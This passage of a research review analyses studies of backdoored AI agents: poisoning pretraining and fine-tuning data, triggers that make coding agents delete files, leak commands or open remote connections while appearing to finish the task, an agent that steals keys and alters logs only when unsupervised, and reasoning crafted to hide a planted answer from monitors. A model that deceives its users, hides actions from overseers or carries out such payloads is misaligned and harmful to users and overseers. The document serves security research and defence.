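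If every attempt had the same probability $p$ of success and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

If every attempt succeeded independently with probability $p=0.018$, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed 44 percent of the time. Hu and colleagues measured only 10.5 percent, so the successes must cluster in certain requests and training runs. Where the rare string worked at all, it worked in about 17 percent of attempts, and elsewhere it failed in all 32.

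This clustering also weakens the justification for the measure, because 32 attempts at one request are not equivalent to 32 users making different requests. If each of those users independently had a 1.8 percent chance of triggering the payload, the attacker would have a 44 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The published figure can therefore understate the danger to a large group of users, even though it greatly overstates the danger to any one of them.

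The researchers checked whether the agent's output contained the command but did not run it. An AI judge reviewed a sample and judged that 98.5 percent of the commands triggered by file paths, and 93.7 percent of those triggered by the rare string, would have worked. The agents were also weak. After all their training, the 4-billion-parameter models gave exactly the expected command for only about 12 percent of ordinary test requests, whether or not their training data was poisoned.

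#### Survival through clean training

Clean training didn't remove the backdoor, and supervised fine-tuning, its first stage, made the backdoor far more effective. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file path as the trigger, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts was 30 percent after pretraining, 92.0 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. With the rare string as the trigger, the rates at the same stages were 0.4, 13.1, 13.8 and 10.5 percent.

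After pretraining, a model can continue a document but has not learned the format in which an agent receives requests and writes commands. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it this format, which also gives it a way to express what it learned from the poisoned data. The three runs also varied widely after pretraining, from 1 to 85 percent, with an average of 30 percent.

Boisvert and colleagues did not test the reinforcement learning stage. They predicted that rewarding an agent only for its results would be unlikely to remove a backdoor, since a backdoored agent still completes its tasks. Hu and colleagues' pretraining results are consistent with this prediction. However, their reinforcement learning stage used only 200 short, single-turn tasks, so the results don't show what much longer reinforcement learning would do.

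The poisoned models rarely produced the payload without the trigger. They never produced it in a standard test of 300 ordinary shell requests, after any stage of clean training. Models trained on the rare string were also tested on the same tasks without the string, and they produced the payload in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. Models with no poison in their pretraining never produced it, even when the trigger was present.

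### Why stated rules worked better than example dialogues

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations were imitation chat transcripts in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated as fact that the trigger leads to the command.

Demonstrations did much worse than declarations, even though they look more like the situation in which the attacker wants the model to act. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file path, declarations led to at least one success in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of requests, compared with 3.2 percent for demonstrations. In single attempts, the success rates were 50.9 percent for declarations and 0.1 percent for demonstrations. With the rare string, demonstrations almost never worked.

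Hu and colleagues propose that a demonstration teaches a pattern of reply and a declaration teaches something about the world. Clean post-training consists largely of dialogues, so it can replace one pattern of reply with another, but it contains nothing that contradicts the statement that a certain path calls for a certain command. The agent can still draw on that statement when it later chooses a command.

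The chat format probably matters too. Chat models mark the beginning and end of each message in a particular format, and an outside attacker does not know which one the developer will use. The researchers therefore wrote the demonstrations in 32 public formats but left out the one that the finished agents used. A model could easily learn to reply with the command in those formats but not in a new one. The declarations avoided this problem because they had no chat format.

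The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. Putting some demonstrations in the agent's real format would help distinguish them, because those demonstrations should work much better if format is the main obstacle. The declarations also came in more than twice as many writing styles as the demonstrations, and Hu and colleagues consider variety important for making the backdoor work in new situations.

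Other research supports the idea that descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in ways that defeat its purpose. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking. In one model, they raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.1 to 7.2 percent, while documents describing the opposite tendency lowered it to 2.9 percent. Realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects and weakened the others, so what a model learns from descriptions does not always last. A rule about a rare trigger may last longer than a general tendency, because clean training seldom includes the situation the rule applies to, whereas a general tendency affects many of the tasks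 in post-training.

It is also unclear whether the backdoored agents hold anything like a belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training on synthetic documents often, but not always, implants facts that a model treats as genuine. The agents could instead have learned a strong association between two pieces of text, which varied documents would also reinforce. Asking the agents about the rule, or giving them a task that requires reasoning from it, would help distinguish the two. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they used a fixed command, and that a payload adapted to each user's system might survive less well.

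### Was the file path really a better trigger?

The result was 92.7 percent with an ordinary file path as the trigger and 10.5 percent with a rare string. The tests also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't establish that a file path is a far better trigger.

The file paths appeared in requests to set up software or machines, and at least some of these mentioned a remote setup script, so the payload of downloading and running a script was a plausible response. The rare string appeared with unrelated tasks, such as checking when files had last changed. The researchers excluded from this second set any requests to download or install something, because these might have prompted the payload without the trigger.

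The trigger's location seems to matter less. In a second test, Hu and colleagues put the rare string at a random point in the user's request instead of in the surrounding text. The rate of at least one success in 32 was 12.5 percent, close to the original 10.5 percent. The remaining gap could come from the unnatural text or from the different tasks, and this experiment doesn't separate the two. The WebArena test of ordinary prose against random identifiers does separate them, because it kept the tasks and payload the same, and its results suggest that natural wording accounts for part of the gap.

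The file-path result is hard to interpret because the published tests don't include the same setup requests with another path in place of the company's. They therefore don't show whether the agents reacted to the company's name or to any request of this type. Models without poison never produced the command, so the poison was the cause, but the trigger may have been wider than intended. After supervised fine-tuning, the poisoned agents produced the command at a rate of 92.2 percent on paths from the poisoned documents and 92.0 percent on new ones. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents had learned the general pattern of the company's paths, but the rates would also match if the path hardly mattered.

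Both triggers were in the prompt when the agent began, so neither was strictly an observation. In real use, a path could appear in a directory listing, or a rare string on a web page, after the agent had taken several steps. The experiment does not test this, but Boisvert and colleagues used triggers that arrived in pages and tool results.

The file path would still suit an attacker targeting one company's machines, because the company's employees would supply the trigger in their daily work.

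### Model size and the amount of poison

Average success rose with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. But results varied widely between training runs. With the file-path trigger, the rate of at least one success in 32 attempts ranged from 24 to 84 percent across the three 1.7-billion-parameter models. The lowest rate for a 4-billion-parameter model was 88 percent, close to the top of that range.

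All three sizes also saw the same amount of text and poison. In practice, developers train larger models on more data, so a fixed number of poisoned documents would make up a smaller share. That would protect larger models only if the attack's success depended on the share. Souly and colleagues found that success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share, both for gibberish after pretraining and for harmful replies after fine-tuning.

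Their figure of 250 documents does not carry over to agents. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents at all three sizes and never obtained the payload after clean training. At 0.1 percent of the corpus, the poison came to roughly 500,000 short documents. These are the results of some smaller amounts, each from a single training run:

| Parameters | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Training tokens | At least once in 32 | Single attempt |
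|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 100 billion | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 100 billion | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 40 billion | 20.8% | 2.2% |
| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 100 billion | 0% | 0% |

The claim that the backdoor survives at a poison rate of 0.0005 percent is based on the result for 2,500 documents. In that test, the agent produced the payload for about 14 of 1,000 requests, each attempted 32 times. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but a rate of 7 in 10,000 attempts would be of little use against a particular victim.

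The third row doesn't fit a simple rule about model size or the amount of poison. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was far more vulnerable than the 4-billion-parameter model. It was also more vulnerable than any of the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on ten times as much poison, whose highest rate was 9.4 percent. It was trained on a smaller amount of clean text, which may have helped the attack, or the run may have been an outlier. Predicting the results for a model a hundred times larger would require more runs at each amount of poison.

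If the poisoned share of the training data turned out to matter, the attack would be very hard to carry out on a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, because poisoning 0.1 percent of it would take about 50 million documents of the length used here.

### What each attacker needs

The three attacks require very different kinds of access. The success rates in this table count each task or attempt once.

| | Direct poisoning | Environment poisoning | Pretraining poisoning |
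|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker must control | Part of the fine-tuning data | A page or tool that the teacher uses | Documents in the pretraining corpus |
| The attacker must know | The format of the agent's actions | That format, and roughly how the teacher will react | Nothing about the model or its later training |
| Parameters tested | 3 to 32 billion | 7 to 8 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Poison | 100 of about 4,000 examples (τ-Bench), 454 of 45,000 (WebArena) | 200 of 4,000 (τ-Bench), 1,242 of 54,000 (WebArena) | About 500,000 documents, 0.1% of tokens |
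| Success | 97% (τ-Bench), 99% (WebArena) | 100% (τ-Bench), 92% (WebArena) | 51% (file path), 1.8% (rare string) |

Pretraining poisoning needed thousands of times as many poisoned items as direct poisoning and still worked less often. This is to be expected, because the direct attacker writes examples in the agent's own format and no clean training follows. However, when Boisvert and colleagues trained some backdoored models further on clean data, most of the effect remained.

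The pretraining attacker needs no contact with the developer, only a way of getting text into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, identify public discussion interfaces on websites as one such way, since they let outsiders add text to pages they do not own. They also developed a method for estimating how much planted text remains after crawling and filtering. Hu and colleagues added their 500,000 documents to a dataset that others had already filtered, so a real attacker would have to publish more than that to get the same number into the corpus. All of the documents would contain the same web address, which would give a developer something to search for even if each document looked harmless.

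## Tests in working coding tools and evidence from outside the laboratory

Most of the agents described so far ran in benchmarks or in simple programs that researchers had built for their experiments. In November 2026, Syros and colleagues put backdoored models into Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three coding tools that programmers use daily. In these tools, the model reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands, often with all the user's permissions. The two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, have 4 and 9 billion parameters and can run on ordinary hardware.

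The attacker in this scenario fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as a useful coding model and then has no control over it, including who downloads it and which harness they use. But the attacker can study the harnesses in advance, because anyone who connects their own model to a harness can read every prompt and tool result the model receives, even if the harness is proprietary. The trigger was a fixed string in the name or contents of a file, which the agent came across while listing, reading or searching files for the user.

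### A tool call as the payload

In many earlier experiments, the model wrote its actions as text, and the surrounding program, or harness, extracted the command. Each harness had its own convention, so a backdoor learned with one might produce output that another could not use. Current harnesses instead give the model a list of tools, with a formal description of the arguments each one accepts. The model answers with a structured call that names a tool and fills in the arguments, and the harness executes the call if it fits the description.

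Syros and colleagues trained their models to produce a valid call of this kind, which takes effect immediately unless the harness blocks it or asks for approval. They tested agents that work without asking for approval at each step.

One payload deleted the user's working files, which also ended the task. Another installed a hook that sent the user's later commands to the attacker, and a third opened a remote connection to the machine. The last two ran alongside the user's task, so the agent could finish the task and mention only the task in its final reply.

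A tool call can fail more easily than a text payload because a small error in its arguments can break it. Every attempt worked in eleven of twelve conditions. In the other, the smaller model attempted the payload in 41 percent of triggered runs and succeeded in 33 percent.

### Matched clean examples

If a malicious call follows a directory listing in every poisoned run, the model may learn to make the call after any directory listing, even when the trigger is absent. To prevent this, Syros and colleagues paired each poisoned run with the clean run from which they had made it. The two are identical up to the tool result that contains the trigger in the poisoned run. The agent's next step then includes the payload, whereas in the clean run the trigger is missing and the agent carries on with the task. Training ignores the agent's earlier steps in both runs, so it concentrates on the point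 where they diverge, when only the trigger predicts the payload.

Boisvert and colleagues also kept the original of each page they poisoned. These clean copies may explain the low false-trigger rates, but neither team reports how often the agent misfires without them.

The pairs also affect the meaning of the poison rate. Syros and colleagues express it relative to a clean set of about 2,400 successful runs, which a larger Qwen model had produced in Claude Code. If the rate is $\rho$, the poisoned share of the whole training set, including the paired copies, is

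$$\frac{\rho}{1+2\rho}$$

The two rates they tested, 25 and 50 percent, therefore correspond to about 17 and 25 percent of the training set. Both shares are far above the 2.5 percent that was enough for Boisvert and colleagues on τ-Bench, where the test tasks resembled the training tasks.

### Success on unfamiliar projects

On new tasks from the same collection as the training data, the attack succeeded in 86 to 100 percent of runs at either poison rate. The harder test used five well-known open-source projects that were not in the training data. The table shows the average success rates on those projects in Claude Code.

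| Payload | 4B model, 25% poison | 4B model, 50% poison | 9B model, 25% poison | 9B model, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files | 63% | 84% | 49% | 94% |
| Leaking commands | 33% | 95% | 58% | 84% |
| Remote connection | 44% | 90% | 58% | 89% |

A higher poisoning rate made the attack more successful in every case, but the larger model was not consistently more or less vulnerable. Most earlier studies tested their agents on data similar to the training data, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks at the lower rate is a reason to treat their results with caution. The poisoned examples also contained written reasoning about the trigger. Without that reasoning, the attack almost never worked on the unfamiliar projects.

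Each figure is an average over five projects with 20 runs each, and includes only the runs in which the agent came across the trigger. In one project, the agent missed the file with the trigger in up to 9 of 20 runs. The highest average in the table, 95 percent, would be 85 percent if all 100 runs were included.

Results varied widely between projects. At the lower poison rate, the 4B model never carried out any of the payloads in one project, but carried them out in 90 to 95 percent of runs in another. How the agent encountered the trigger doesn't fully explain this. In two projects the agent encountered it by reading a file, but at the lower rate the 4B model deleted the user's files in every run of one project and no run of the other. With only five projects, the averages are a rough guide to what would happen in a sixth.

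Each condition also included 100 runs of the same tasks without the trigger. In these runs, the payload never appeared in eleven of the twelve conditions and appeared five times in the twelfth, always in the same project. Zero appearances in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of untriggered appearances of up to about 3 percent.

### Moving to another harness

All the poisoned examples for the main experiment were in Claude Code's format. Syros and colleagues also ran the same models, poisoned at the higher rate, in the other two harnesses, Pi and Codex, without any adaptation. In this comparison, the 4B model carried out the payload in 97 percent of runs in Claude Code, 74 percent in Pi and 37 percent in Codex. The 9B model's rates were 91, 77 and 63 percent.

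They attribute this to the format of the tool call. Claude Code and Pi both offer a tool that takes a shell command directly, but in Codex the model has to build the call from two parts, so the malicious action looks different from the one it learned. When the models did produce the payload in another harness, it matched the original almost perfectly, which suggests that the difficulty is in starting the action rather than reproducing it.

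The results for individual projects complicate this account. In Pi, the 4B model succeeded in 85 to 95 percent of runs in four projects and never in the fifth, although Pi's shell tool is similar to Claude Code's. In Codex, the 9B model succeeded in every run in one project and never in another. The harnesses also have different system prompts, so measuring the effect of the tool format alone would require changing only the shell tool within one harness.

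An attacker may also want the backdoor to work in only one harness. Syros and colleagues trained a version that needs both the trigger and a tool unique to Claude Code in the list of available tools. The agent doesn't have to use this tool. The training data included examples with only the trigger and examples with only the tool.

With both the trigger and the tool present, the 4B model carried out the payload in 63 percent of runs and the 9B model in 95 percent. When the researchers removed the tool from the list but left the trigger, neither model carried out the payload. Neither did so in Pi, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of the training examples with the trigger and without the tool were in Pi's format. The models had learned to stay inactive in that harness, and the experiment doesn't show how they would behave in one they hadn't seen in training. The 9B model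 also carried out the payload in 1 to 5 percent of runs without the trigger.

Tests in a simplified setting can miss this kind of backdoor. Syros and colleagues cut Claude Code's roughly 40 tools to a small subset for their own main tests, to keep the agents light. An evaluator who did the same could unknowingly remove half of the activation condition, and would then see no malicious behaviour even if the right file contained the right string.

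### Recovering the lost performance

The poisoned fine-tuning made the models worse at coding, so Syros and colleagues added a short phase of reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 ordinary coding tasks. The model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training reinforces those that scored better than the others. The table shows scores out of 100 on two benchmarks, one of terminal tasks and one of real bug reports, and the success rate of the payload that leaks commands.

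| Model | Terminal tasks | Bug reports | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4B, with backdoor | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9B, original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9B, with backdoor | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

The smaller model ended up better than the original on terminal tasks and two points worse on bug reports. The larger model hardly improved. The claim that it regained most or all of its performance depends on leaving out runs that exceeded the time limit. Without those runs, it scored 57.8 on terminal tasks, compared with 51.3 for the original, and 57.9 on bug reports, compared with 59.2.

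Leaving out runs that timed out helps distinguish a slow model from an incapable one. But a user who never gets an answer will count that as a failure, and if difficult tasks time out more often, the remaining ones are easier. After the poisoned fine-tuning, the 9B model timed out on 92 bug reports, twice as many as before.

The backdoor may not have caused the initial loss. Syros and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered performance by about five points, which is close to the losses here. Fine-tuning a copy on the clean runs alone would show how much the poisoned data added to the loss. Giving that copy the same reinforcement learning would show whether a backdoored model can compete with a clean one given equal training.

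The attack success rate barely changed, probably because the coding tasks did not contain the trigger, so training never penalized the models for producing the payload. Hu and colleagues also found that backdoors persisted in weaker agents on short tasks. Further training for general skill therefore gives users little assurance that a backdoor is gone, whether the attacker or an honest developer does the training.

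### The search for a real case

Syros and colleagues kept their models off public model sites. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone else releasing a model with a harmful action trained into its weights. Matsuoka reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of any learned backdoor in a released model. Reese and colleagues report that the US research programme TrojAI tried its detection methods on models from public repositories and had identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

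*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, says that hidden behaviour of this type "has already happened in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a model that researchers altered to state falsehoods and uploaded under a name resembling a real one. However, PoisonGPT was a demonstration, and its payload was text.

#### A trigger in the template

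The closest real case became public on 27 November 2026. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models, uploaded by two separate actors and downloaded 2,428 times in total. The number of people affected may be lower, because one person can download a model several times.

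The attacks used the chat template, a small program in the model file that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. In one group of models, a certain phrase in the user's message caused the template to add a false, hidden system instruction for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The other group, Mir2k, targeted the human user. Its template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that would unpack malware hidden at the end of the model file. Mir2k's creator published the files first and activated the template days later, so an early inspection would have found nothing.

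To the user, the models behave much like a backdoored agent when the trigger phrase is present, but nobody trained their weights to do this. The template supplies the instruction each time, as in a prompt injection, and the model may not obey it. Replacing the template removes the attack without changing the weights. An inspector can also read the template, but has no comparable way to read a rule in the weights.

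#### Malicious code and hijacked agents

Other model files contain ordinary malware that runs before the model reads any input. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes counterfeit models on Hugging Face that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. Matsuoka cites an earlier count by the security company JFrog of about 100 harmful models on the site, including one that gave an attacker remote access as soon as the victim loaded it.

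Attackers have also reached agents through the software around them. In July 2025, according to Matsuoka, an official release of Amazon's coding assistant contained an attacker's instruction to delete local files and cloud resources. The instruction failed because of a syntax error. A month later, malware in the software package Nx prompted coding agents already installed on victims' computers to help search for sensitive files. In May 2026, malware in about 323 packages added itself to the startup settings of coding agents, so that it ran again whenever a session began. Agents running a model without a backdoor would have been just as exposed to all three attacks.

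Reese and colleagues mention press reports alleging that an intern at ByteDance interfered with the training of the company's models by manipulating code. The reports don't describe a trigger or a planted action, but the alleged interference involved the type of access an insider would need to create a backdoor.

### Poisoned repositories and unmodified agents

A coding agent with clean weights can also run malicious code because a project contains it. This is easy to confuse with the attack by Syros and colleagues, since in both cases the agent opens a project and then harms the user's machine. But here, as in a prompt injection, the project has to contain the malicious code or instruction itself, not just a trigger.

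Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured how much the user's request affects whether an attack succeeds. They planted secret-stealing code in 20 real projects and ran Codex with the unmodified model GPT-5.4 on them 1,920 times, about 480 times for each type of task. The secret reached the attacker's simulated server in 45.5 percent of runs for running the project's tests, 24.9 percent for installing the project, 14.8 percent for adding a feature and 8.6 percent for fixing a bug. An agent that runs the tests executes the poisoned test file as part of the task, while one that fixes a bug reads and changes files more selectively. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions led to more warnings, often after the code had run, but did not significantly reduce thefts.

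*Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the attack. The system finds code that the agent is likely to execute during a given task, hides the payload where a reviewing agent finds it least suspicious, and revises the disguise when the target agent detects it. Across four types of payload, it succeeded for 65 percent of attempted projects in Claude Code and 75 percent in a harness running a DeepSeek model. The most successful payload, at over 90 percent, was a "backdoor" in the sense of a hidden entrance in the project's software, not a change to the model's weights.

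These figures look similar to those for the backdoored Qwen models but measure something else. The automated attacker could try again after a failure and needed five to eight attempts per project on average, whereas Syros and colleagues counted each run separately. With a single attempt at a random location, the attack on the DeepSeek agent stole data in only 3 percent of projects and never destroyed files. The 384-project benchmark that Yang, Hou and colleagues built also includes only projects in which the attack had worked at least once.

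An investigator could run the same project with an unrelated model to find out which kind of attack has occurred. A poisoned project may well mislead that model too. In the benchmark, data-theft attacks designed against Claude Code worked an average of 79 percent of the time in the other three harnesses. A project that contains only a trigger should have no effect on a model without the backdoor.

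### How TrojAI assesses agent backdoors

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI program in 2019 to develop ways to find backdoors in finished models. In the program's final report, Reese and colleagues call agents the next frontier for this research. They consider backdoors in agents more powerful and harder to detect than those in chat models, because the attacker can take over a whole decision process and the payload is an action.

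One example is AdaptiveBackdoor, in which the agent first works out whether a person is supervising it. In a demonstration, it looked for settings that switch off user confirmation, or judged from the wording of a request how much the user knew about computers. It stole private keys and altered the logs only if it concluded that nobody would notice. The trigger is a conclusion the agent draws from what it observes, so there is no fixed string to search for.

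The programme did not test this assessment. Its evaluation rounds covered image recognition, language tasks, reinforcement learning, cybersecurity and, towards the end, language models. Reese and colleagues list agents, advanced reasoning models and models with more than 7 billion parameters among the areas it covered only partly or not at all. They base their view of agents on published research, and several of the agent attacks they discuss alter an agent's memory or configuration files rather than its weights. The report is better evidence that official researchers take the threat seriously than that agent backdoors are especially hard to find.

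They also warn against taking comfort from the absence of hidden triggers in real systems, because attackers have more to gain from planting them as companies and governments hand more work to AI.

### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

Suppose $n$ backdoored models are in circulation, and each has an independent chance $d$ of someone discovering the backdoor and confirming it publicly. The probability that there are no reports at all is

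$$(1-d)^n$$

If there are 50 such models and the chance $d$ for each is 10 percent, this probability is about 0.5 percent, so the silence would be strong evidence against there being that many. If $d$ is 1 percent, the probability is 61 percent, and the silence is very weak evidence. Nobody has measured $d$, but there are several reasons to think it is small.

A user is unlikely to discover a backdoor by accident because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out, backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions. The scan of 3.27 million repositories would not have found a backdoor trained into a model's weights either, since the tool that Düzgün describes checks templates and hidden data without running the model. The scan found five malicious models, but this does not show how many of the others have backdoors in their weights.

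If a backdoor makes an agent delete files, the victim may blame an ordinary mistake by the agent, a poisoned project or malware on the computer. Confirming a backdoor would require the exact model file, a record of what the agent had read and a demonstration that the behaviour depends on the weights. An input that makes the model misbehave is not enough, because clean models can also develop weaknesses that look like planted triggers, as TrojAI's researchers found.

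There are also reasons to believe that such backdoors really are rare. If a popular model had a backdoor with a common trigger, someone would probably have noticed it by now. Attackers also have easier options. Malicious code in a model file requires no training and, as Matsuoka notes, works more reliably than a learned rule, whereas the attack on the Qwen models took hundreds of poisoned runs and a second phase of training. This difference in effort will matter less if sites such as Hugging Face get better at blocking malicious code and templates, because those checks would not catch a backdoor in the weights.

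## What the experiments show about corrupted reasoning

An agent's reasoning trace, the thoughts it writes before acting, gives a user a chance to notice a backdoor before it does damage, but only if the backdoor shows in the trace. Researchers have trained backdoored models that differ widely in this. Some reach a correct answer by a route the attacker chose, some reason soundly and then give a wrong answer, and others write that they have seen the trigger and will carry out the payload.

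These cases can overlap. Syros and colleagues trained coding agents that could acknowledge the trigger in their reasoning, leak the user's commands and still complete the task. Three questions are therefore separate: whether the reasoning is sound, whether it mentions the trigger and whether the final result is right.

### A correct answer by the attacker's route

In their thought attack, Yang and colleagues tried to steer a translation agent towards one of three tools without changing its final answers. The table shows how they divided the 80 translation examples among the tools. The full training set for the model, Llama-2-7B, had about 4,000 trajectories.

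| Share using the target tool | Examples with the target tool | Examples with each other tool | Share of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean) | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| 25% | 20 | 30 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 1.0% |
| 75% | 60 | 10 | 1.4% |
| 100% | 80 | 0 | 1.9% |

The experiments tested each model on 100 translation requests and 100 other requests, and measured success in two ways. One measure counts the runs in which the agent used only the target tool for the translation. The other counts the runs in which it called the target tool at least once, even if it also used another.

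The paper shows the success rates for each share in a bar chart, without exact figures. Yang and colleagues conclude that the poisoned agents were more likely to call the target tool on translation requests, while completing about as many tasks as the clean agent. However, the scale for completed tasks runs only to 40 percent, so even the clean agent seems to have failed more than half of them. A similar average also doesn't show that the runs that used the target tool ended in a correct translation.

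The 25 percent condition is a weak test of the attack, because even unbiased data would contain the target tool a third of the time. The examples favour the target tool only in the conditions at 50 percent and above.

The agent's choice of tool matters even when the translation is perfect, because an attacker who runs the tool can read every contract or medical letter the agent sends to it, and the user has no bad result to investigate. Whether the agent uses the tool at least once is therefore the right measure for eavesdropping. Exclusive use would matter more to an attacker who earns money from each call.

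How much the attack adds depends on how often the agent would have used the tool anyway. Suppose an agent picks one of three translators at random for each document. The attacker's tool then has a

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10}\approx 0.98$$

chance of receiving at least one of a user's ten documents, without any backdoor. A planted preference could bring in the other documents too, but the attacker gains most if the agent would otherwise rarely choose their tool.

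The trace of such an agent includes the tool's name in every run, but a reader who didn't know who operates the tool would see nothing wrong. A list of approved tools, enforced by the harness, would be a better defence than reading the agent's thoughts closely.

### Sound reasoning before a wrong answer

Early attacks on written reasoning corrupted the steps themselves. In *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker put worked examples with faulty reasoning into the prompt. The model imitated them and reached a wrong answer, but someone who checked the steps could find the error.

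In *MirageBackdoor*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model reason as usual when a question contained the trigger, but then give an answer that the attacker had chosen. They worked with models that answer mathematical and common-sense questions in a single reply, not with agents that use tools.

This is hard to train because the answer is only a few words at the end of a long passage. Most of the training signal comes from the reasoning, and the model strongly tends to give the answer that its reasoning supports. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained the model to follow its answer with an assessment of whether the attack had worked. Reinforcement learning then rewarded accurate assessments as well as the planted answers. In use, the software stops the model after the visible answer, so the user never sees the assessment. It might appear if the software let the model continue.

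The researchers poisoned 5 percent of the training data and tested five models on four sets of questions. They counted an attack as successful if the model's final answer was the one the attacker chose. The table compares the average success rates with those of a simpler method, which trained the model to give the planted answer and nothing after it.

| Model | MirageBackdoor | Without the extra text |
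|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 96% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 72% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 65% |

The simpler method was erratic. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it succeeded every time on common-sense questions but failed every time on one of the mathematical sets. MirageBackdoor's lowest success rate on any model and question set was 64 percent. Average accuracy on ordinary questions was at most one percentage point below a clean model's. Further training on 1,000 clean examples from each set, followed by reinforcement learning, lowered the attack's average success rate on the smallest model only from 96 to 92 percent.

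#### How sound was the reasoning?

Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to label each reasoning trace as valid or invalid. On school arithmetic problems, it labeled 93 to 98 percent of the traces valid when the trigger was present, depending on the model tested. The rates without the trigger were within about one percentage point of these, so the trigger made no visible difference to the quality of the reasoning.

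"Valid" seems to mean plausible here rather than correct. Without the trigger, the smallest model answered only 53 percent of the questions in one math set correctly and 49 percent in another, yet GPT-5 rated 90 and 92 percent of its triggered traces on those sets as valid. Since about half of the model's answers are wrong even without the trigger, much of its reasoning probably contains errors that GPT-5 missed or did not count. The experiment is good evidence that the triggered reasoning looks normal, but weaker evidence that it is correct.

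A monitor could instead check whether the answer follows from the reasoning. Zeng and colleagues also tested this with GPT-5. The check caught 80 percent of attacks on the common-sense questions, 62 and 46 percent on two sets of mathematical questions, and 6 percent on school arithmetic, an average of about 49 percent. They write that it works well on structured mathematics and less well on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but their figures show the opposite. The low rate on school arithmetic is surprising, because it should be easy to compare the result of a calculation with the answer given. Until someone explains it, the average is a poor guide to how well such a check could work.

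#### From answers to actions

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not cover code generation or reasoning with tools. In an agent, a mismatch between reasoning and answer could be a thought about deleting one temporary file, followed by a command that deletes something else. A model that can give an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning might learn to do this, but an agent's loop adds a difficulty that is absent from a question-answering test.

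In the tests, the wrong answer ended the run, but an agent's wrong action would usually return a result that becomes part of the context for its next thought. The model might then notice the mistake and try to undo it, or describe it openly. To keep the backdoor hidden, an attacker would also have to train the model to ignore the result or explain it away. The attacker would not need this extra training if the wrong action came last in the run or its result looked like that of the intended action.

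### Reasoning that mentions the trigger

In the poisoned examples that Syros and colleagues wrote for their coding agents, the model acknowledges the trigger in its reasoning before making the malicious call. After the call, it notes that it has carried out the payload and goes on with the task. To find out whether this text was necessary, the researchers removed it from the poisoned examples and trained the models again. They kept the higher of their two poison rates and used the payload that leaks the user's commands. These are the attack success rates, on new tasks from the same collection as the training data and on the five unfamiliar projects:

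| Poisoned examples | 4B, familiar tasks | 4B, unfamiliar projects | 9B, familiar tasks | 9B, unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With acknowledgement | 85.9% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 84.1% |
| Without acknowledgement | 1.6% | 1.0% | 60.9% | 0.0% |

Without the acknowledgement, the smaller model hardly learned the backdoor. The larger model carried out the payload in most familiar tasks, but in none of the runs on the unfamiliar projects.

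The acknowledgement probably helped so much for two reasons. First, it names the trigger, so training directly rewards the model for noticing the trigger. Without the acknowledgement, the model has to work out from the malicious call alone which of the thousands of words in its context mattered. Second, the acknowledgement gives the model a reason to make the call. Without it, the rest of the reasoning is presumably about the user's task, so the model has to act against its own reasoning to make the call. Zeng and colleagues describe the same obstacle. Recognising a trigger and acting on it may be separate abilities, and the acknowledgement could help with either.

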